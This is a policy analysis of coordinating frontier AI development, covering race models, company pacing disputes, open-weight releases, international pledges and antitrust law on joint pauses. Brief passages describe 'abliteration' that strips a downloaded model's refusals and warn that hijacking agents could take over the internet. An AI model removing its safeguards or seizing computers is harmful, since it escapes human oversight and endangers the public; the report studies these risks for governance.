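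A working system is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's system works, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the safety levels at which no team gains by changing only its own.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. These are the risks of disaster that their formulas give in four cases:

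| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Every case is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no reason to gamble to make up for it. The last row shows that when enmity is moderate and skill matters little, sharing everything can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

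Real developers cannot go back to not knowing how capable their rivals are, since they can test a rival's product on the day it comes out. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, so its percentages are not forecasts. But it does suggest that an agreement should disclose companies' precautions rather than their capabilities, because the dangerous knowledge in the model is about capability. Knowing that a rival has kept its promises builds the trust that a stag hunt requires, while knowing that the rival is two weeks behind tempts the leader to hurry. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company ran the required tests without telling competitors the scores. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that too much secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

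### Disagreement about the danger

The heads of the leading companies disagree about the downsides of racing, although both games assume that the players agree. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI was increasingly building its own successors. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had published *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay in which he describes "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and objects to the idea that only an extreme concentration of power can keep AI safe. Someone who holds that view could see common rules administered by a few leading companies as a danger in themselves.

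In a post on X answering calls for a slowdown, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that every developer can already move at a safe pace without waiting for the others. He wrote that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, and that companies are liable if their models cause harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same.

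If a company thinks the common tests would prevent nothing that it wouldn't prevent anyway, it no longer subtracts the harm of a possible accident from the value of racing alone, and so puts that value at 5 rather than 3. Racing is now its better choice whatever the other company does, even if it trusts the other company to be careful. For this company, the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Its more cautious rivals also have less reason to be careful, because they can no longer count on it to do the same.

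Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for failures that customers notice. An agent that deletes its user's files will lose users. But a criminal who gets help with a cyberattack has no reason to switch models, and the victims have no say in which model the criminal buys. Still, Meta delayed Muse by several months without any competitor promising to do the same, which is good evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the prisoner's dilemma, that no company will slow down alone.

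It is harder to reconcile with Meta's warning that delaying a release "even by a month" could lead the United States to lose its lead. The warning appears in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, a comparison of five companies' proposals by Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026). Zuckerberg also gave it to President Trump in a private call, according to Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026). The two positions are consistent if one company's delay is harmless and only a delay for every American developer would help China. In that case, Meta objects to general rules but can accept delays for testing.

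Pielemeier and colleagues think the companies' most consequential disagreement is over pacing, the deliberate slowing of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic wants a government agency that can block a dangerous release. OpenAI would strengthen the government's existing testing centre but doesn't address whether it should have that power. Google would have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. Meta rejects review before release but proposes that companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials would learn about a model earlier than under Anthropic's plan, but they couldn't block its release. The companies may therefore be able to agree on early access even if they can't agree on pacing.

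### Leaders, followers and their investors

A rule that slows all companies equally keeps them in their current order. That suits the leader better than it suits companies trying to catch up, and they may also suspect that the leader designed the rule to stay ahead.

This suspicion helped to stop one plan in September 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google had proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and SpaceX's Elon Musk told Trump that it would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026) summarises this account in Korean from The Wall Street Journal.

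Blocking the plan may have given the three companies more influence. According to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the White House told them to agree on standards within the industry first, and they are now setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its first round of evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though its standards could apply to them later. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry and that these developers will have little say in its standards.

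The opponents have money at stake too. In *Gang of 3*, an article for investors, Duprey (2026) links their position to the hundreds of billions of dollars they have committed to AI infrastructure. Nvidia sells the chips, so it would earn less if developers built more slowly. This shows that the three had a motive, but not that it decided their views. Anthropic, on the other side, was preparing to sell shares to the public while it called for a slowdown.

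Investors make a company less patient, which in the prisoner's dilemma means a lower discount factor. A company that must repay debts or attract buyers for its shares within six months cares more about this quarter's revenue and less about later gains. A common rule can relieve part of this pressure, because if every developer delays a release, no chief executive has to explain to investors why a rival was first. However, the rule does not postpone the company's debt payments.

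Companies that oppose strong rules may still sign weak ones. Two weeks after the reports about the Hassabis plan, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated the draft, and that Huang helped gather support. The one-page text had no penalties or timeline; its deadlines came later. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on it, but did not sign. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Amodei has since cited it as support for giving outside evaluators access across the industry. Weak texts can be useful in this way, but the signatures are little evidence of which costly duties the companies would accept.

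### Models that anyone can copy

Developers that publish their models' weights find many proposed rules hard to follow in practice. A company can filter dangerous requests on its own servers, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters. People can also alter the model so that it stops refusing such requests, a technique called "abliteration".

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that President Macron arranged in November 2026, shows how negotiators dealt with this. In the full text, available in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies. They only "acknowledge the risk" of safeguards being removed and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight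 development. This looser wording allowed open-weight developers such as Mistral AI to sign, but it does not require them to do anything about abliteration.

Those benefits are real, because outside researchers can study an open model closely and small companies can build on it without depending on a large one. Open models also fit Zuckerberg's view that spreading power keeps people safe. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that Meta has changed its AI strategy over the past year but still supports open models. Google joined a statement in favour of them in July 2026, so a ban on publishing weights would divide even the companies that want common rules.

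A workable rule would require developers to test a model before they publish its weights, because they lose control of it afterward. The tests should include attempts to remove the model's safeguards, since someone will try this once the weights are public. Such a rule would be stricter for open models than for closed ones with the same abilities, and open-weight developers will object. The stricter standard is justified only for harms so severe that a later correction would come too late.

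### The missing signatures from Paris

The Paris Call also tested how many countries and companies would sign a common text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Dutch government's list from the following day adds the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine countries, and omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

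The Paris declaration's demands were too light to explain why some companies did not sign it. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Google is helping to found the Standards Authority and signed the Dumfries House Principles a few weeks after Paris, so its absence there is poor evidence that it opposes common rules. Microsoft signed in Paris but not at the White House. Companies seem to be choosing between hosts and texts as well as deciding whether to accept rules at all. Because there are several pledges, each company can cite the one it prefers.

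No Chinese company is on either list, but three Chinese developers, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, accepted the Seoul commitments. None of the three published the promised framework in time, and several signatories from other countries also missed the deadline.

American companies disagree about what competition with China requires. Zuckerberg fears losing a single month. Anthropic also wants democracies to stay ahead, but it argues that they have a substantial lead in computing power, and Amodei concludes that coordinated pacing could gain time without giving up the American lead. The dispute is partly about how long that lead is. A three-month delay for safety tests would more than use up a one-month lead, but would leave nine months of a one-year lead. Independent testers could estimate the lead by recording how long Chinese models take to match the results of American ones.

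Chinese developers have their own reasons for caution. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips. To a Chinese company, this can look like an offer to accept limits while it is behind and cannot buy the chips it needs to catch up. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the company has high exposure and a small share of the upside. Governments would have to improve the offer, since Anthropic cannot lift export controls. They have started with a smaller step, a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

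### Amodei's pacing plan and Karpf's objection

Amodei's plan tries to build trust within each company, then among companies, then among countries, though the steps can overlap:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has promised to do this whatever its rivals do.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs government support, partly because competition law may forbid it.
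3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Under pacing, developers would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, though he gives no probability. He believes an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but he still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable.

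Until such laws exist, Amodei relies partly on a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. For example, when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has the most influence over others but also speeds up the field by staying in the lead.

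The spread of company safety frameworks gives this idea some support, although governments had also asked for them at Seoul, so competition was not the only cause. A job candidate can easily see whether a company has a framework, but not whether it tests its models thoroughly, so the race to the top probably works better for visible practices than for expensive ones. Zuckerberg relies on much the same competitive pressure when he argues that trustworthy models will win customers, but unlike Amodei, he thinks it is enough.

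In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but expects commercial ambition to outweigh his concern. Anthropic is ahead in the race and is preparing to sell shares, and Amodei's concern has not delayed the sale. Karpf argues that all of the proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Anthropic wants the government to require the testing and auditing that it already does, which would cost its rivals more. Karpf also rejects the comparison with supervisors who work inside banks, because governments require those supervisors, and he does not believe that such monitoring works without the threat of heavy fines.

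Companies that care only about their own payoffs can still keep a common agreement if they trust one another enough, as in the stag hunt. A rule can also be good for the public even though its author profits from it. But Anthropic's interests may change, and it can withdraw a promise that it made alone, so rivals have little reason to restrict themselves in return. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders would learn more from seeing it hold back a profitable model while a rival released one.

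Experience in other industries supports Karpf's point about enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a voluntary programme of the American chemical industry, with the body that inspects nuclear power stations on behalf of their operators. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions. Karpf's objection is therefore strong against a pacing plan that depends on goodwill, but weaker against the laws that Amodei also asks for, as long as Anthropic does not write them.

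### What an agreement can change

An agreement can do more about distrust than about the other obstacles. It can be written to take effect only when every important developer has signed, so that no company has to be careful alone at the start. It can also provide for inspections that detect cheating quickly, and cover duties that remain worthwhile if one company fails to comply. In the example with six developers, suppose being careful is worthwhile for a company as long as at least four of the other five comply. Each company then needs to be only about 77 per cent sure that each of the others will comply, rather than 92 per cent. Reporting incidents is a duty of this kind, because five companies' reports are useful without the sixth, but preventing a catastrophe is not if one reckless developer is enough to cause it.

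Drafters can also choose whether the rules preserve the leader's advantage. An equal limit on speed keeps the gap between companies as it is, while a ceiling on capability makes the leader wait for the others to catch up. Followers should therefore prefer a ceiling and leaders a speed limit, which gives them something to bargain over. Companies would still face pressure from their debts under either rule, but disappointing investors would do them less harm because their rivals would be held back too.

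Companies don't have to agree on the size of the danger if their duties depend on test results. For example, a rule might require a developer to delay a release only if its model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack on its own. A company that thinks the danger is small can sign because it should expect the rule to have little effect on its releases, and one that thinks the danger is large can sign because the rule will delay a model that proves dangerous. Both still have to trust the test and the people who run it, which is the issue in Meta's complaint about the influence of three rivals.

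An agreement among companies can do much less about weights that are already public, or about developers that stay outside it, than about its members' own models. It could allow members to release a model they have held back after an outsider releases an equally dangerous one. That would make signing less risky, but it would also let the least careful developer in the world determine when members stop holding back.

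## Reaching an agreement without breaking competition law

A competition lawyer would see a clause that sets when rival companies must hold back a model as an agreement to limit supply. American law treats such agreements harshly even when the motive is good, so a company's lawyers have to examine a safety plan before anyone discusses it with a rival. They check whether the plan involves an agreement or leaves each company to decide for itself, whether it restricts what anyone may build or sell, and whether the companies would exchange information that their sales departments could use.

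Developers must also consider who might sue. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and that the DOJ can also prosecute. State attorneys general can sue too. But businesses and individuals bring most antitrust cases, and they can recover three times their loss. Suppose that ten million subscribers each lose $2 a month in value because of a joint three-month delay. Their total loss would be $60 million, so they would be awarded $180 million if they won. They could sue even if the federal government were persuaded that the delay was wise.

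### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide a market or limit output, are normally illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering the justification.

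The leading statement on output limits comes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about how many football games colleges could show on television. In a passage that Felstead quotes, the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn such limits outright "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The Court instead applied the rule of reason to college football, because a league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules, but the NCAA still lost.

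Developers could ask for the same exception. Courts also sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with, and an AI safety pause would be new to them. But developers would find it harder to argue that their product depends on cooperation, because one company can build a model alone, whereas a football match takes two teams.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may fail as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the association could not defend its ban by arguing that competition was dangerous.

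A developer that defends a pause by saying that racing is dangerous makes nearly the same argument. The developer would do better to show that cooperation improves the product, for instance by giving customers a model that two companies' testers have checked. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction, but he doubts that a company's general counsel would want to spend years in court testing this.

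### Ranking cooperation by legal risk

Felstead's analysis suggests a rough order of risk, although the details of a plan can move it up or down.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Low | Including prices, customer data or release dates |
| Joint testing | Low for public models, higher for unreleased ones | Learning what a rival will launch, and when |
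| Common standards | Moderate | Shutting out smaller rivals, or agreeing to do no better than the standard |
| Joint limits on release | High | Agreeing on dates or on who gets access |
| Coordinated pause | Highest | Binding promises to stop, with penalties |

A good purpose does not make it legal for competing developers to agree on prices or divide up customers. Two developers that agreed on a minimum price for their safest models to fund safety research would still be fixing prices. They would be dividing the market if one agreed to serve businesses and the other consumers, even if their aim was to avoid duplicating work.

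Sharing information can be risky under competition law even if nobody agrees to act on it. Singh makes this point about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access to Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software. The members share technical data and good practices, which Singh warns could lead them to behave alike in the market. Singh also warns that excluded companies could call the arrangement a joint refusal to deal with them. Google, for example, could secure its browser before smaller rivals had a chance to secure theirs.

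The second complaint depends on who chose the members. A developer that decides alone who may use its model is in a much stronger position than one that lets existing members vote on new ones. Singh wants the government to examine how long the exclusive access lasts and whether members use the model only for repairs.

### Two cautious experiments

The members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying advances in capability that are specific to frontier AI. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works.

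Later testimony suggests that cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum has been limited. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported large Chinese campaigns of distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, against their models. The companies could have compared suspicious accounts, network addresses and coded fingerprints of the prompts. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, as testifying that antitrust law had forced members to be "fairly conservative" about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

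Information about threats is the least legally risky kind to share, but companies still delay sharing it, partly because of how they use their lawyers. An engineer who finds a flaw that also affects a rival's model has to ask the legal department before calling anyone. The answer depends on the facts and takes time, so a busy engineer may not ask. A small company with no antitrust lawyer has even more reason not to share what it finds.

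Meserole's members want legal protection, so they have a reason to stress the problem. Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep companies from cooperating. Still, the testimony is specific about what the members did not discuss, so it is better evidence than a general complaint that the law is unclear.

In the other experiment, in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. This could reveal weaknesses that a developer's own tests had missed. However, the companies tested only models that were already public, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release them.

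*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) offers the explanation that the companies may have feared closer attention from regulators if they shared unreleased models. The International Center for Law & Economics repeated this suggestion in comments to the DOJ and FTC, but it cited that article, so the two are a single conjecture. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to hide an unfinished product from a rival.

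An outside evaluator could avoid both problems. It could collect each company's tests, run them on the other's unreleased model and report the results only to the company that built the model. Neither company would learn how capable the other's next model was or when it would come out.

### Four versions of a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most developed scheme for a coordinated pause in 2023. It has five steps:

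1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

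The third step causes most of the legal trouble, because it makes one company stop work over another company's test result. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What makes a developer stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, if there is no hidden understanding |
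| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | High; probably a limit on output, illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all developers use | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

In the auditor version, rivals sign nothing with each other. Each promises the auditor that it will pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's has. A court could still find an agreement among the developers, since each knows that the others have made the same promise. Felstead sees an argument for applying the rule of reason if the auditor is independent and uses objective tests that leave it no discretion. That argument would weaken if the developers chose the auditor together and could dismiss it.

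Voluntary pausing is legally safest because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Companies may watch one another and act alike as long as they haven't agreed to do so. But a company that fears losing its lead to a defector has little reason to pause without an agreement. It wants a promise, notice of any failure, inspections and a penalty for cheating. These are also the evidence a plaintiff needs. A written promise proves that there was an agreement, the notices show that the parties carried it out, and the penalty shows that they meant it to be binding.

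The difference is visible in two invented clauses:

> **Clause A.** If any member's model fails the biological weapons test, all members will suspend work on comparable models until the committee votes to resume. A member that breaks this rule will pay $500 million.

> **Clause B.** A member whose model fails the biological weapons test will publish that fact within ten days. Each member will decide for itself what to do about its own models, and will publish its decision.

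Clause A would reassure a developer that its rivals will stop, but it would also give a plaintiff most of what they need to make a case. Clause B is much safer in court, but it leaves every member free to carry on. It could still help if customers or regulators react to the published decisions. Members would also have to avoid private promises to stop together, which would turn Clause B into Clause A.

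### A lawsuit made of public statements

Leaving the promise out of the contract may not prevent a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on press reports and executives' public statements and cites no leaked messages or confidential witnesses.

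In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's pacing essay as an offer and the reply from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as an acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, meaning official permission to hold them. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also argue that the talk of a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk.

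The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Lehane confirmed that the companies were working together, but that could mean working on tests or standards. Several executives can also favour a slower pace without promising one another anything. But the plaintiffs do not have to show that the safety concerns are false, and they do not allege that they are. If a court found an agreement to limit output and applied the per se rule, sincere concern about safety would not be a defence.

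In the suit, asking whether a plan is legal should not count heavily against the company that asked, because cautious companies would then stop asking. Lawyers will still tell executives to address public proposals to the government. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. An executive who writes "Congress should require every developer to pause" is therefore safer than one who writes "we will pause if our rivals do".

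### Letters, research statutes and guidelines

A company can ask the DOJ about a plan in advance by requesting a business review. The DOJ may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to answer. A statement that it does not intend to sue describes only its present intention, and no response binds private plaintiffs or the states. If the DOJ declines to answer, the company could be worse off than before it asked, because the government would know about a plan it had not approved.

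Just Security notes that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for a newly discovered threat. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the DOJ worked faster and issued several letters declining to challenge cooperation among medical suppliers, according to Singh. Developers could avoid much of the delay by submitting a standing procedure for review before they need it. For instance, the Forum could submit its categories of information and its rules for who sees them, and then share individual warnings without a new review each time.

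Felstead wrote in late 2025 that nothing prevented developers from requesting such a review, but that none had yet done so. Companies that complain of legal uncertainty would be more convincing if they had tried to reduce it by requesting a review.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research firmer protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason when they judge companies for making or carrying out a contract for a joint research venture. Companies that notify the DOJ and FTC can also limit damages to the actual loss, which would reduce the award in the example of the ten million subscribers from $180 million to $60 million.

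Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint work on safety tests and technical benchmarks. It would not cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. It also requires a contract, so it would not cover an urgent telephone call between two researchers. Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow restrictions on output that are tied to a specific danger, limited in time and open to review.

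The same Act covers standards bodies, which may matter to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It protects the body itself but not the companies taking part. The body must also follow open and balanced procedures that allow appeals, so a few leading developers cannot get this protection just by calling their meetings a standards body.

General guidelines could help companies that do not want to ask about each plan. The DOJ and FTC had published guidelines in 2000 with "safety zones" in which they presumed cooperation to be lawful. A collaboration qualified if its members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market. A joint research project also qualified if it competed with at least three independent research efforts. Felstead observes that these safety zones would seldom help frontier developers, since an agreement among them is useful only if it includes most of the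 leaders.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. On 23 February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new guidelines, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges Updating the Collaboration Guidelines*. In the meantime they advised businesses to consult the statutes and case law. Several groups, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, asked the agencies to address AI safety directly. The agencies had issued nothing on AI safety by early August, and antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in mid-November.

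New guidelines could quickly settle simple matters, such as which facts about an attack companies may share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, though, and Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law the following year. Guidelines cover only how the government will enforce the law, so they do not bind private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*.

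### The dispute over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption want Congress to do the same for AI. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would let companies share information and help one another against listed dangers, which include theft or distillation by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of a model to reduce one of these dangers.

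Companies planning a delay would first have to send the DOJ a written notice naming the specific danger and the scope of the restriction. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the listed dangers overall.

Suppose two developers find that their new models give a science graduate substantial help with a biological weapon. Under the bill, they could notify the DOJ that both will withhold the models until their filters block 99 per cent of test requests. Because the notice must name a specific danger, the bill would suit the pauses that Alaga and Schuett describe better than a general, lasting promise to improve models more slowly.

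Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had still not enacted any exemption when *Buist* began in September.

Companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes further than the Senate bill's danger-by-danger approach. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and argue that safety talks need a proper structure until there is real leadership in Washington. The Trump administration also dismissed the request, calling it "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

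Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts that companies are sincere when they ask for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions. The two requests can be consistent, since an exemption could let companies agree on safety rules until a law takes effect. Congress could test their sincerity by offering an exemption that expires when binding safety rules begin, which a company should accept if it wanted the exemption only for the interim.

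Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another argued that *Professional Engineers* may forbid weighing safety against competition, and that the agencies lack the expertise to do so. This expert preferred guidance because officials can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the talk of waivers suggests.

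Just Security replies that existing law does not protect the most useful measures. If several companies limited a powerful new model to trusted users at the same time, distillers would find it harder to copy, but a court could treat the joint limit as illegal per se. The article also argues that the burden of proof and the DOJ's powers make abuse of the bill highly unlikely. Its writers developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral.

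Their reply is convincing about information on threats, where the benefit is clear and a narrow exemption would weaken competition law only slightly. The case for exempting delays is weaker as the bill stands. Companies must notify the DOJ but need not wait for its approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The notices would be secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn why a product was late. The bill explicitly bans price fixing, market division and boycotts only in the part on sharing information, although its requirement that delays be solely for safety would limit abuse. A 90-day limit on delays and a public summary of each notice would address most of these concerns without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

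Regular review would also help in court. Satia, a speaker in PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, advises companies to tie each restriction to the collaboration's stated purpose and to check periodically that it is still justified. Restrictions defensible at the start can become risky as circumstances change. A living agreement, which provides for its own revision, can give companies a record of those checks.

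### Pauses required by law

Developers do not need an exemption from competition law if a statute orders them to stop. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The statute would have to set the threshold itself or give an agency the power to set it. California's SB 53 does neither, so it would not excuse an agreement with rivals to stop at a common point.

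Encouragement from officials also gives companies less protection than an order. The *Buist* complaint stresses that no agency compelled the companies to slow down. By that reasoning, the White House's request that developers agree on standards within the industry would not protect every agreement they reached. The Defense Production Act offers a middle option by allowing the president to arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence. Companies then have a defence against antitrust claims over what they do to carry out those agreements. Felstead suggests studying whether the Act could cover AI safety.

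### How European law differs

The European Union also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but under its treaty such an agreement may be lawful if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in the market. Companies can defend even a serious restriction on these grounds, whereas an American court applying the per se rule would not hear the defence. A pause among all the leading developers would have particular trouble showing that it left real competition in the market.

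The EU also has an exemption for joint research, which could help with shared safety tests. Like the American research statute, it generally excludes agreements to limit output. The AI Act provides a firmer basis for common safety work because its duties apply to each developer separately and require no agreement with rivals.

In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do better. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. A shared safety protocol for AI could create the same problem if its members treated the common standard as a maximum. The protocol should set minimum requirements and state that members may test more thoroughly, install stronger safeguards or wait longer before a release.

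## Choosing common measures and limits

Developers that can lawfully agree on a limit still have to decide what to measure. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to slow the industry down but disagreed on the measure. OpenAI proposed limiting how well a model predicts text. Anthropic replied that this would stop some weaker models and allow stronger ones.

To work in a common rule, a measure has to do four things:

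1. It has to track danger, so that a model on the wrong side of the limit really is riskier.
2. It has to mean the same thing at every company.
3. It has to be hard to game, because a company near the limit will look for ways to change its score without making its model any safer.
4. Outsiders have to be able to check it without exposing secrets that would help a competitor or an attacker.

### What pretraining loss measures

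Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from an enormous collection of text. The second stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Pretraining loss applies only to the first stage and measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better.

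The loss on one token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In this invented example, two models predict the same four tokens:

| Token | Model A's probability | Model A's loss | Model B's probability | Model B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| Second | 25% | 1.39 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Third | 80% | 0.22 | 90% | 0.11 |
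| Fourth | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| **Average** | | **1.15** | | **0.73** |

Perplexity expresses the same result as *e* raised to the average loss, which is about 3.2 for model A and 2.1 for model B. On average, model A's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among about three equally likely tokens, and model B's are as uncertain as a choice between about two. Researchers also call the average loss "log-perplexity" because it is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

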